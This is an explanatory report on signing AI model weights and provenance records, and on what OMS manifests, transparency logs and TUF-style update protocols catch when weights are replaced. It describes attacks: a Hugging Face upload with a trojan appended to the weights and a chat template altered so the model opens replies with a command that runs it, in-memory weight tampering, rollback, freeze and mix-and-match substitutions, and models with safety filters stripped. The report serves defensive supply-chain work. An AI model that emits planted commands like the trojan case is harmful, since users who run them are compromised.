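# Integrity of provenance records when model weights are replaced after signing

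## What is signed, and how weights come to be replaced

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they largely determine what the model outputs. Publishers distribute weights as files, which some now sign. Some attach provenance records, which are signed statements of what a model is, who made it, what it was made from, or how it performed in tests. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that the files came from the publisher and that nobody altered them on the way.

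But weights change after signing. A publisher may correct a fault and release the new files under the old name, a customer may fine-tune the model (train it further on other data), or a server may load new weights while it is running. The older record may then fail its check, which alerts someone, or it may keep passing while describing a model that is no longer in use.

### A model on disk

A checkpoint is the set of files that hold a model's weights at one point in its history. Large checkpoints are split into pieces called shards. In an example from Hugging Face's guide *Instantiate a big model*, saving the language model BioMistral-7B produces nine files: six shards holding 29 GB of weights in total, two configuration files, and an index that maps each parameter's name to its shard.

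A model that works on text also needs a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model takes as input. One six-shard repository on Hugging Face has three tokenizer files. Editing the tokenizer or the configuration can make the same weights produce quite different text, and checking a signature that covers only the shards would not reveal the edit.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, compares this string to a fingerprint and lists the properties that let it serve as one. One property is that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash as a given file, which stops an outsider from swapping published weights unnoticed. Another is that nobody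 can feasibly find any two files that share a hash, which stops a dishonest publisher from preparing harmless and harmful versions with the same hash in advance.

Repositories already use hashes to keep track of files. When the Hugging Face user arthrod added a 10.5 GB shard, the change history recorded a three-line pointer with the shard's SHA-256 hash and its size. A downloader can use that hash to detect a damaged file. It does not protect against someone who controls the repository, because that person can replace the pointer along with the file.

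*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes for altered data. This guarantee depends on the underlying mathematics. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is unclear whether any signature scheme in use for models is affected, but the newer post-quantum standards are not affected.

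Since a model consists of many files, publishers sign a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of file paths, each with the hash of that file. The OpenSSF format is one open standard for such manifests. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature over the whole list because, with separate signatures, an old shard and a new shard might each carry a valid signature and still not belong together. To verify the model, a customer checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of every file on disk and compares it with the hash in the manifest. The model signature is valid only if all the hashes match. The publisher can also compute a single root hash so that other documents can refer to the whole model by one short string.

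### Merkle trees and transparency logs

A Merkle tree reduces a long list of entries to one hash, the Merkle root, in a way that lets anyone check a single entry without fetching the rest. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define one for a log of website certificates. The log hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash remains:

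- leaf = H(0x00 || entry)
- node = H(0x01 || left || right)

Here H is the hash function and || joins two strings. The different prefixes stop an attacker from passing off an inner node as an entry.

A log with seven entries, d0 to d6, can prove that d3 is in its tree by supplying three hashes: the one for d2, the one for the node above d0 and d1, and the one for the node above d4, d5 and d6. The verifier hashes d3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. For a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough.

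A transparency log is a public list, built on such a tree, that its operator can only add to. A second kind of proof shows that today's list still contains everything in yesterday's. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, propose logging every signature on a model. A customer could then be sure of getting the same version as everyone else, and a publisher who watches the log could spot a signature it never made. The log makes both kinds of abuse detectable if someone checks it, but doesn't prevent them. Laurie and his co-authors add that a misbehaving operator could still show different lists to different people.

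Sigstore, the service that Meiklejohn and colleagues build on, issues the signer a certificate that may last only ten minutes and ties the signing key to a login identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log entry lets users verify a model at any time after the certificate expires. A signature on an old model therefore does not lapse when a newer model appears.

### What a provenance record adds to a hash

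A matching hash establishes which bytes a customer has. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that a signature over the hash, on its own, gives no information about what the model does or how it was made.

CoSAI sorts the claims a publisher can sign into three kinds. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash. A provenance claim names the process and inputs that produced the model, such as the training data or the parent model. A property claim attributes a quality to the model, such as a benchmark score. A named identity vouches for each claim, and the customer has to decide whether to believe that identity. The practical reason for signing provenance, according to Google (2023), is that a correct signature on a finished model does not address a compromised training process, whereas a signed account of how the model was built may.

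All such claims refer to a particular time. The publisher vouches for what it found when it signed, and a benchmark score describes the weights that were tested.

### How weights are replaced

The people who hold the records are often not the people who change the weights. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that one team generally trains a foundation model and another deploys it. Between them, the two teams can replace weights in five main ways.

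- Someone overwrites a file in storage. The path stays the same and the bytes change.
- An owner moves an alias, meaning a name, tag or branch that can point at different weights over time. The old files may still exist, but the name no longer leads to them.
- Someone derives a new model by fine-tuning the old one, merging it with another, pruning it, or quantizing it (storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory). CoSAI asks for a new signature after any such step.
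- An operator adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights applied on top of the base model. Every base file keeps its hash, yet the outputs change.
- A running server receives new weights. Some serving software offers this as a feature, a hot swap, and no file on disk need change at all.

Most weight replacement is routine maintenance. Labs tidy their repositories. For example, one commit on Hugging Face deleted a folder of shards, along with its index and tokenizer. Companies also quantize models to fit their hardware.

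Some replacements are attacks. In November 2026 a security researcher, Düzgün, scanned 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them, according to the Russian report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). In the best-documented case, the uploader had appended a Windows trojan after the weights in the model file, where programs that load the model do not read. According to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, the first of these files appeared on 14 November with no means of starting the trojan, and on 26 November the uploader changed the chat template, the text that formats a conversation for the model. From then on, the model opened its replies with a command that would extract and run the trojan if the user executed it.

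The weights were the same throughout. A customer who had kept the hash of the whole file from 14 November would have noticed the update, but a signature would have offered little protection because the attacker uploaded the file and could have signed both versions. Five repositories in three million is a minimum, because the scan looked for hidden programs and suspicious templates and would have missed a backdoor trained into the weights.

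Honest publishers are also at risk. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let strangers upload models under the owners' names.

### Four questions

A provenance record can be invalid or stale. It is invalid for a set of files if the check fails, because a hash does not match or the signature does not verify. It is stale if the check passes but the record no longer describes the current model or the running one. Running the check reveals an invalid record, but detecting a stale one requires information from elsewhere, so a single check cannot settle all of the following.

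1. Are the bytes those that the publisher signed? Hashes and a signature answer this well.
2. Is the signed version the current one? The manifest alone cannot settle this, because the publisher wrote it before the next version existed.
3. Are the checked bytes the ones in memory? CoSAI advises verifying just before loading, which can be slow. Meiklejohn and colleagues needed 32 minutes to hash the 2.3 TB repository of Llama-3.1-405B on a machine with 128 virtual processors, though only about a second for Llama-3.1-8B. Even a check at that moment does not cover later changes. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, ran an attack in their laboratory at a security vendor in which a malicious Python module rewrote weights in the memory of a graphics processor.
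4. Do the claims made about the old weights hold for the new ones? Often nobody knows. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections and leave its performance on tasks intact, as reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Sometimes the change is the whole point: Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models whose tags advertised that someone had removed the safety filters.

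### One model, two versions

Suppose a publisher releases a model called Heron, which consists of four files: a configuration, a tokenizer and two weight shards. In March it signs a manifest for version 1 and a statement that Heron scores 81% on a test of medical questions. A customer downloads the files, verifies them and starts using them. In June the publisher fine-tunes Heron, which changes both shards, and releases version 2 under the same name with its own manifest. The customer keeps using version 1.

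| Question | Publisher, offering version 2 | Customer, running version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the bytes those that the publisher signed? | Yes, by the June manifest | Yes, by the March manifest |
| Is the signed version the current one? | Yes | No |
| Are the checked bytes the ones in memory? | On its own servers, only if they have reloaded since June; on customers' machines, it cannot tell | Only if the customer checked at loading and nothing has changed since |
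| Do the claims about the old weights hold for the new ones? | Unknown until it repeats the test | Not at issue yet: the 81% describes the weights the customer runs |

The customer's check gives the same result in July as in March, so the customer has to learn about version 2 some other way. Staying on version 1 may be sensible. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* lists fixed weights as an advantage of downloadable models, because a company may have to repeat all its tests when a provider imposes an update. But if version 2 fixes a security flaw, the outdated record is a hazard.

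Suppose the customer's machine fails in August, and a script downloads Heron again by name and checks it against the March manifest. The configuration and tokenizer match, but both shards fail, so the record is invalid for these files. There was no attack, but a malicious overwrite would have caused the same failure, so the customer needs the publisher's signed June manifest to distinguish the publisher's update from an attack. If the script fetched the June manifest automatically, every hash would match, but the customer's paperwork would still list 81% for a model that nobody has run the test on.

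## Specifications: which changes break a signed manifest

Whether a replaced file breaks a signature depends on which files the publisher hashed and how the customer's software compares them with the files on disk. The documentation for the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), which Maruseac and colleagues announced in June 2025, is detailed enough for a reader to predict what a check will report after most changes.

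### The layers of an OMS signature

The reference implementation of OMS is an open-source library from the Sigstore project. According to its source code, the library hashes the model's files, builds a statement from the hashes, signs the statement, and then writes the result to a separate signature file.

By default, the library computes one SHA-256 hash per file. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* also describes an option that splits large files into 1 GB pieces and hashes each one, so that a multi-core machine can process them in parallel. This makes the manifest longer. Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, has four files. If each of its two weight shards held 5 GB, hashing by piece would produce 12 entries instead of four.

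The hashes cover the files' bytes, not the numbers that the bytes encode. If someone loads Heron and saves it again as three shards, every weight keeps its value but the files no longer match the manifest. Sigstore's developers mention hashing individual tensors (the arrays of numbers inside the files) as a possible later option, but for speed rather than to solve this problem.

The library puts the hashes into a statement in the in-toto format, an open format for claims about software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies by hash what the claim is about, and a predicate, which holds the claim. In OMS, the subject is the model's root hash, according to ralphbean's *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, and Sigstore's *model_signing* describes a predicate that identifies every component of the model. In the README of Sigstore's *model-signing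 1.1.1* (2025), however, each file is a separate subject. That README probably describes an older layout, since Sigstore's *Releases* list a change to the payload format before version 1.0. The difference doesn't affect whether a changed file is detected, because the signature covers the whole statement in both layouts.

The statement and its signature go into a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), which Red Hat says saves publishers from distributing two files. The outermost layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature: a public key, a chain of certificates, or, for a Sigstore signature, a certificate, the log entry's timestamp, and a proof that the entry is in the log.

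According to CoSAI, the signature is kept in a separate file because storing it inside the model file would have required an extension to every weight format, and new formats keep appearing. CoSAI also says that existing standards such as SPDX, which companies use for lists of software components, could have held the hashes but do more than model signing needs. However, whoever replaces the model can also replace a separate signature file.

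OMS lets the publisher sign with a bare private key, a certificate from its own company or a public authority, or a short-lived Sigstore certificate. CoSAI worries that long-lived keys can leak, which would let a thief sign replacement weights. A Sigstore certificate names either an account at Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated job. For a job on GitHub's build service, the identity consists of a repository, a workflow file and a branch. None of these identities has to name a model, so checking the signer's identity may not reveal that someone has swapped one signed model for another.

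### What the customer's software compares

Verification then runs as follows.

1. The customer supplies the model directory, the signature file and the expected signer, either as an identity and its login provider or as a public key or root certificate. The library has no default for the signer. It could not sensibly trust whatever key it found in the bundle, since an attacker could have put that key there.
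2. The library checks the signature on the statement and, for a Sigstore signature, the signer's identity and the proof that the log contains the entry.
3. It reads the signed manifest out of the statement. It also detects how the publisher hashed the files and, since version 1.1.0, which files the publisher told it to ignore.
4. It hashes the files in the directory in the same way.
5. It compares the new manifest with the signed one and reports failure if they differ.

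CoSAI would add the customer's policy to these steps. The customer first decides whether to trust the identity. After the hashes match, the customer checks any further claims and rules, such as a ban on certain file formats.

The comparison in step 5 has an exact form. Let M be the signed manifest, D the directory, I the ignore list and H the hash function. With a valid signature, the default check passes if

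- {(path, H(file)) for every file in D that is not on I} = M

Version 1.1.0 added an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, with a weaker condition:

- H(file at path) = h for every pair (path, h) in M

By default, the check fails if anyone adds, deletes, renames or edits a file outside the ignore list. With the option, added files do not make it fail. The default check stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, a file that only points to another location.

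### Six changes to one manifest

Suppose the publisher signed this manifest for Heron in March (the hashes are invented and shortened). The publisher put README.md, which holds the model's description, on the ignore list and distributes the signature file outside the model directory.

| Path | SHA-256 |
|---|---|
| config.json | 4b1e…a907 |
| tokenizer.json | 9d07…51cc |
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors | c2a8…0f3e |
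| model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | 71f3…8bd4 |

| Change | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| One bit of the second shard flips | Fails |
| Someone substitutes another model's tokenizer | Fails |
| Someone adds an adapter file that the manifest does not list | Fails by default, passes with `--ignore_unsigned_files` |
| Someone rewrites README.md | Passes |
| Someone alters a second copy of the weights in another format, and the customer hashes only the first copy | Passes for the files checked |
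| Someone replaces the directory and the signature file with another model from the same signer | Passes |

A flipped bit gives a shard a completely different hash, but the check doesn't show whether a failing disk or an attacker caused the change. When Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted its configuration file, the verification command reported only "Signature mismatch". Since version 1.1.0, the error message also describes what differed, which helps a customer decide what to download again.

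Replacing the tokenizer causes the same failure even though every weight is intact, as would adding a space to config.json. The format does not distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones, so customers will probably see some false alarms. For example, IBM instructs users to make sure that Git has fetched the actual weight files before they verify. A user who skips this step may have only the short pointer files on disk, which fail the check even though nobody has tampered with anything.

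The added adapter can change Heron's outputs even though all four listed files still match, if the program that loads Heron also applies an adapter it finds in the directory. IBM's instructions therefore require that nobody has added, removed or modified files. CoSAI suggests that model hubs could reject uploads containing components that the manifest doesn't list. A customer who switches on `--ignore_unsigned_files`, perhaps because a download tool leaves its own files in the directory, gives up protection against added files.

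Changing README.md doesn't break the signature because the publisher excluded the file. Sigstore's documentation says ignored files are ones that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the publisher won't distribute, and it gives README.md as an example. By default, the library skips only Git's own files. Excluding README.md is reasonable if people only correct typing errors in it, but on Hugging Face the file is also the model card, where publishers often report test results. Someone with write access could change Heron's score there from 81% to 91% without breaking the signature. Sigstore plans to let publishers include model card information in the signed statement, which would protect anyone who reads the signed copy from such a change.

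Checking only one format of a model saves time. CoSAI describes a hub that offers the same model as Safetensors files, which hold only data, and as pickle files, which can run code when a program loads them. A customer who uses the Safetensors copy can hash only those files and compare the hashes with the manifest. The result applies only to the Safetensors copy and becomes misleading if the serving software later falls back on the pickle copy, so a customer who checks one format should also delete or block the other.

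In the last case, the signature is valid and matches the files. The check passes because the same company signed both models and the customer checked only that the company had signed the files in the directory. The check would have failed if the attacker had left Heron's signature file in place. A customer can guard against the swap by recording Heron's root hash at approval and requiring the same hash at each later check. securesign's *Model Transparency* describes a `digest` command that computes this hash. A publisher could also sign each model under a separate workflow identity, but this would not stop a rollback to an older version of Heron, because the older version has the same signer.

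A malicious distributor can deliver a different model from the same publisher, or an old one, with a valid signature. CoSAI's statement that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model therefore doesn't cover these substitutions, though it holds for altered bytes if the customer checks every file.

### What the signature covers in time

A matching manifest supports CoSAI's integrity claim. Provenance and property claims need separate statements, and replacing the weights affects them differently. When the June weights overwrite the March weights, the March integrity claim fails against the new files. The statement that Heron scored 81% remains correctly signed and is still true of the March weights. Software that verifies the statement's signature, but does not compare the hash in the statement with the hash of the files, will attribute the March score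 to the June weights.

CoSAI places publishers at three levels of maturity.

- At level 1, the publisher treats the model as an opaque file and ties its content to the signer's identity.
- At level 2, it also signs the links between a model and what it came from, so that a customer can follow the model's ancestry.
- At level 3, it signs structured records of how it developed the model, what properties the model has and which rules it complies with, and customers' software can apply policies to them automatically.

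As of 2025, OMS provides level 1, and CoSAI expected later releases to support signed provenance. Level 2 would help the customer whose August download failed verification against the March manifest, because a signed June record naming the March version as its parent would suggest an update rather than an attack. None of the levels includes a way to learn that a newer version exists.

Even at level 3, the integrity guarantee doesn't cover changes made before signing or after verification. According to CoSAI, a valid signature shows that nobody tampered with the files between when the producer assembled and signed them and when the consumer verified them.

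CoSAI advises the publisher to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication, and a signature made at publication would cover the altered weights. It still recommends a second statement at publication, to record that the model went through the proper release process. It advises the customer to verify right after downloading and ideally again just before loading the weights from disk into memory.

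This shortens the check-to-use gap (the time between verifying data and using it, during which the data can change) but does not close it. Larger models take proportionally longer to hash. In the 32-minute run on Llama-3.1-405B described in the previous section, someone could have changed a file hashed in the first minute during the remaining 31 minutes, and the loader would then have read the changed bytes. An operator can reduce this risk by making the files read-only before hashing begins, but the operating system provides that protection, not the signature.

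### Records added after signing

Models also accumulate signed statements. ralphbean follows one model from a workstation to a production server. The producer signs the files, then adds a list of components and a provenance record that follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for describing how software was built. A public hub might also sign the files it received, although Hugging Face had no such feature when ralphbean wrote. A company's security team then checks the model and signs a summary of its findings, and its quality team adds test results. Before serving the model, the production system checks for the statements it requires from both teams.

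A SLSA record is useful after a replacement because it describes where the new weights came from. If June's Heron came from the usual training pipeline, the record can list the pipeline and the inputs, and a customer's policy can require both. Sigstore has a separate project that generates such records for models built with GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Platform. Each record applies only to the hash it lists.

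Storing these statements in the model's directory makes the default signature check fail, because the check treats each one as an unlisted file. Heron's signature would fail as soon as the quality team saved its test results there, even though no weights had changed. Each statement also identifies the model by its root hash, which is computed using the same ignore rules as signing. Unless those rules excluded the statements, each new one would change the root hash, and the earlier statements would no longer match the directory.

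The publisher could wait and sign everything together, but ralphbean points out that a company wanting to drop one of the publisher's statements would then have to drop the publisher's signature too.

Ralph Bean of Red Hat, the engineer behind the account, proposed a change to the library in December 2025. *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025) would make the library skip signature files and other signed statements by default, recognising them by file name. Each statement would rely on its own signature. People could then add records throughout a model's life without invalidating the original signature.

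The proposal has a drawback that Bean does not discuss. Nobody could forge or edit an excluded statement, but anyone with write access could delete one without causing a failure. A policy that requires a statement from the quality team would expose the deletion of a favourable result, but not of an unfavourable one if a later, better result were still there. Companies that want to detect such deletions need a separate record of which statements exist, such as a transparency log.

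A companion proposal, *Implement append functionality for claims.jsonl attestations* (Bean), would have collected all the signatures in one file, one per line. For compatibility, the library would have read only the last line. The order of the lines would therefore have mattered, because once a hub had appended its own signature, verification would have failed for a customer expecting the publisher's identity.

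The library's maintainers had not merged the exclusion by 8 April 2026, when Bean marked it as a draft because the working group wanted a general proposal from Maruseac on exclusions before adding more options. The next day, Bean closed the companion proposal and moved its contents into another proposal.

Registries for container images (packages that bundle software with what it needs to run) can avoid the problem. ralphbean recommends that the registry store each statement as a separate object that links to the model, so that adding a statement doesn't change the model's hash. securesign's version of the signing tool attaches its signatures to images this way by default.

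### A proposed chain from training data to output

OMS covers only files. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that starts with the training data and ends with each answer the model gives. Every record refers to the one before it.

- The training record holds a Merkle root over the hashes of all the training documents.
- The weight record holds a hash of the model's tensors and a hash of the training record.
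- If someone quantizes the model, a further record holds the hashes of both versions, the size of the rounding errors in each layer and the hash of the quantization tool.
- The deployment record ties the hash of the deployed weights to a signing key for that one deployment. It also has a field for a hardware attestation, which is a report signed by a processor stating what software and settings a machine started with.
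- The output record holds hashes of the answer, the request and the weights, with a time and a deployment number.

An auditor can start from one answer and trace the records backward, checking each signature and hash. If an operator loaded new weights, reported their hash correctly and kept the old deployment record, the check would fail at that record because its weight hash would not match the reported one.

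Two of the changes to Heron would have different results under the chain and OMS. Saving the same weights as three shards breaks the OMS manifest but should leave Sharif's weight hash intact, since that hash covers tensors, not files. Replacing the tokenizer also breaks the manifest, but the draft's weight record has no field for a tokenizer hash, so it would remain valid. The draft also specifies that signers hash the tensors in "canonical order" but doesn't define that order, so two implementations could compute different hashes for the same model.

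A more serious weakness is that a dishonest provider could silently substitute a cheaper model, one of the threats on Sharif's list, and keep writing the old weight hash. The provider's own software writes the hash into each output record, and the provider holds the signing key. The hardware attestation may make this harder, but the provider attaches it at deployment, before any hot swap. In the draft's routine check for customers, comparing the weight hash with known versions is optional.

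The draft has no official standing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, publishes such drafts as working documents. This one has a single author, from the London company CyberSecAI, and its "Standards Track" label describes only its intended status. According to its front matter, it should be cited only as work in progress, and this version expires on 2 October 2026. Sharif wrote in March that no production system signed individual outputs in this way.

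### Whether anyone runs the check

A specification defines the correct result of a check, but it doesn't ensure that anyone runs the check, and the software may not follow the specification. Version 1.0.1 of Sigstore's library fixed a bug that made the command-line tool, after a failed verification, also report that verification had passed and exit with the success code. Deployment scripts usually rely on that code, so a script using the faulty version would have loaded an altered model even though the format required a failure and the library had detected the mismatch.

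Much of the checking still depends on the customer. IBM asks users to install the library and type in the expected identity. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that its serving software, NIM, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums but leaves users to verify the signatures separately. The checksums will catch a damaged download, but they would catch a deliberate replacement only if the attacker could not also change the list of checksums.

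Automation could remove some of this dependence on each team remembering the command. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates models in Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run software across groups of machines. With such a tool, an operator sets the rule once, but still has to install the tool and specify whose signatures to accept.

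## Update protocols: old signatures that still verify

A customer can check every file at every start, with software that works correctly, and still load a version that the publisher has withdrawn. The publisher signed that version when it was new, and the signature still verifies. To learn whether a version is current, the customer also needs a signed statement that the publisher keeps renewing and that expires when the renewals stop. Developers of ordinary software updaters have worked on this problem since the late 2000s, and most of what they built could work for models too.

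### Three attacks with genuine files

Suppose the publisher of Heron, the imaginary medical model, signed version 1 in March, version 2 in June and version 3 in September. It made version 3 because version 2 sometimes recommends dangerous doses for children, and it has deleted version 2 from its website. Each version comes with a filter, a small separate model that screens Heron's answers and has its own signature. An attacker controls a mirror (a server that holds copies of files for others to download) but has none of the publisher's keys.

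- **Rollback.** A clinic running version 3 loses a disk and downloads Heron again. The mirror supplies version 2 with its June signature, the check passes, and the clinic is back on the faulty model.
- **Freeze.** A hospital still running version 2 asks the mirror every night for news. The mirror repeats its answer from August, that version 2 is the latest, and the hospital never hears of version 3.
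- **Mix-and-match.** The mirror supplies version 3 of Heron with the filter from March. Both signatures verify, although the publisher never released or tested the two together.

A single manifest stops an attacker from mixing shards within one model, but it gives no protection to components that the publisher signs separately.

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, separated three things that an updater has to authenticate: an update's content, its timeliness, and its consistency (whether the files belong together). They compared 16 updater configurations then in use, including those of Firefox and several Linux distributions. None used signed files to establish timeliness. Some relied on the encrypted connection to the server, which doesn't help if an attacker controls the server, and others had no protection. Ubuntu's updater,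 for example, had signatures for content and consistency but nothing for timeliness, and OMS is in much the same position today.

### How The Update Framework dates a release

Samuel and colleagues designed a remedy called The Update Framework (TUF), which its developers have since turned into an open specification. TUF divides the publisher's authority among four roles, each of which has its own keys and signs its own file.

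| Role | What its file contains | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Replacing lost or stolen keys |
| Targets | The length and hash of every file that customers may install | Stopping altered or unlisted files |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets file | Stopping mix-and-match |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the newest snapshot file | Stopping freezes |

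All four files carry an expiry date and a version number, which guards against rollback. An automated process re-signs the timestamp file at short intervals, so the timestamp key has to stay on a connected server. According to The Update Framework specification, the root, targets and snapshot keys should stay offline. A customer's software looks for an update as follows, checking signatures before accepting each file.

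1. It notes the time and uses that time for every expiry check. It starts from a root file that came with the software and fetches any later root files one by one.
2. It fetches the timestamp file. If the version number is lower than the last one it accepted, it reports a possible rollback. If the file has expired, it reports a possible freeze. If the number is the same as before, there is nothing new and it stops.
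3. It fetches the snapshot file and compares it with the hash and number in the timestamp file. No targets file may have a lower number than before, and none may have dropped off the list.
4. It fetches the targets file and compares its number with the one in the snapshot file.
5. It downloads the file it wants and checks the length and hash against the targets file.

Suppose Heron's publisher uses TUF with a timestamp file that expires after one day, and the clinic's software has stored the September version numbers. If the mirror sends the June targets file, its version number doesn't match the one in the snapshot file. If the mirror also sends the June snapshot and timestamp files, their version numbers are lower than the stored ones. A new customer has no stored numbers, but the June timestamp file expired in June, so the rollback fails for them too.

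The mirror can hide version 3 from the hospital for at most a day, because after that it has no unexpired timestamp file to resend. The hospital still can't get version 3 from this mirror, since anyone who controls a connection can block a download, but it does get a warning that something is wrong. The March filter fails because the September snapshot file lists the filter's newer targets file.

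To withdraw version 2, the publisher leaves it out of the September targets file. The old signature on the model remains valid, but the software finds no entry for version 2 and refuses to fetch it. If version 3 turned out to be even worse, the publisher could return everyone to version 1 by issuing a fourth targets file that lists the March weights. Because the counter applies to the targets file rather than the model, the software doesn't flag a deliberate return to an older model as an attack.

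TUF controls only what customers download. A server that already has version 2 on its disk keeps running it until someone intervenes.

### What a thief can do with each key

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is stored on a connected server. Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with different sets of stolen keys, assuming the attacker can also answer customers' requests.

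| Keys stolen | Malicious files | Freeze | Mix-and-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until another role's file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The separation is weaker if a publisher also automates the snapshot role and keeps both keys on one server. An attacker who breaks into that server gets both keys, leaving the targets key as the only protection against malicious files.

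A role can also require signatures from several keys, such as two out of three, so that a thief needs two keys. If each key had a 1% chance of theft in a given year and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing at least two would be 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Thefts of keys kept in the same safe are not independent, so the benefit depends on how separately the publisher stores them.

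To replace keys, the root role signs a new root file with both the old and the new keys. If the old file required two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs at least two from the old keys and three from the new. A customer who has been offline for years can follow the chain of root files one at a time.

Someone who has stolen keys can also sign files with enormous version numbers, so that every later genuine file looks like a rollback. The specification calls this a fast-forward attack. To allow recovery, customers' software deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root role replaces the keys for either one, and restarts the version count.

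These protections depend on correct software and a correct clock. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in go-tuf, a TUF client. For every role except root, the client compared the new version number with zero instead of the last accepted number, so the rollback check always passed. Version 0.3.0 fixed the flaw. The specification still lists wrong clocks as an open question, and a customer whose clock is months behind could accept a timestamp file that expired in June.

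### A counter in the device

Android Verified Boot, which checks a phone's operating system as the phone starts, has a simpler defence against rollback. Each signed system image contains a number, the rollback index, and the phone stores the highest index it has accepted in a place that ordinary software can't rewrite. The phone starts an image only if

- index in the image ≥ index stored in the phone

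The stored-index check needs neither a network connection nor a clock, so it would suit a company that runs models on isolated machines. Without either, however, it cannot detect a freeze, because a phone that never receives an update has no new index to compare. A new device starts with a low stored index, so it accepts old images until it has run a newer one.

A counter also handles Heron's case badly. To block version 2, the publisher would have to give version 3 a higher index than version 2's. Every device that had run version 3 would then also refuse version 1, which never had the dosing fault. With TUF, the publisher can remove version 2 from the list and keep version 1.

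### What model formats and hubs offer

OMS has no equivalent of a rollback index or a timestamp file. The manifest contains no version counter or expiry date, and the verification library doesn't store the results of earlier checks. A customer who receives Sigstore signatures could improvise a rollback check by using the times in the log entries to reject any signature older than the last one accepted. This would have protected the clinic from version 2 but would not have helped the hospital, and it would fail if the publisher signed an old version again.

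Hugging Face keeps a history of commits, and a customer can pin a download to one of them. Pinning prevents silent replacement, but a customer who pinned version 2 would stay on that version after the publisher released a fix. When a customer asks which commit is newest, only the encrypted connection authenticates the hub's answer. Samuel and colleagues already thought this arrangement fragile in 2010.

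Sigstore uses TUF, but only to deliver the public keys of its log and its certificate authority. Customers therefore have no comparably protected way to learn which version of a model is current.

A publisher could use TUF for weights. The framework does not interpret the contents of the files it delivers, and the publisher can add extra data to each entry in the targets file, such as a model's version number. Heron's publisher could list the shards, the manifest and its signature there today. The larger obstacle would be that customers' download tools would have to run the five steps.

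A hub that hosts many publishers should also not be able to sign on their behalf. TUF lets the hub's targets role delegate part of its authority, so that only Heron's publisher can sign for files under Heron's name. *Diplomat* (2016) develops this idea for community repositories such as PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Its analysis of PyPI requests found that the scheme could protect over 99% of users even if an attacker controlled PyPI unnoticed for a month. The share could differ for a model hub, since it depends on what people download and how many publishers keep their own keys offline.

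Size would be a problem too. In a prototype for PyPI, Samuel and colleagues gave each of about 8,000 libraries its own delegated role, and the file that listed them all came to 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed. Hugging Face has more than three million public repositories. At the same size per entry, the uncompressed list would exceed 500 MB, and it would change whenever a publisher released anything. The specification now allows shorter entries that contain only a version number. It also lets a repository group its files by hash, so that the list covers groups instead of individual projects.

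### Signatures made with a stolen key

Withdrawing a faulty model differs from withdrawing trust in a key. Samuel and colleagues distinguish implicit revocation, in which trust expires on a set date, from explicit revocation, in which someone has to tell customers to stop trusting a key. Explicit revocation takes effect as soon as customers hear of it, but an attacker who can freeze updates can also block the warning. An expiry date limits how long customers who miss the warning will keep trusting the key.

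Without either mechanism, a signature that users should reject still verifies. In 2008 an intruder used a Red Hat signing system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat believed that the key had not left its protective hardware, but customers had no secure way to learn that they should reject those packages.

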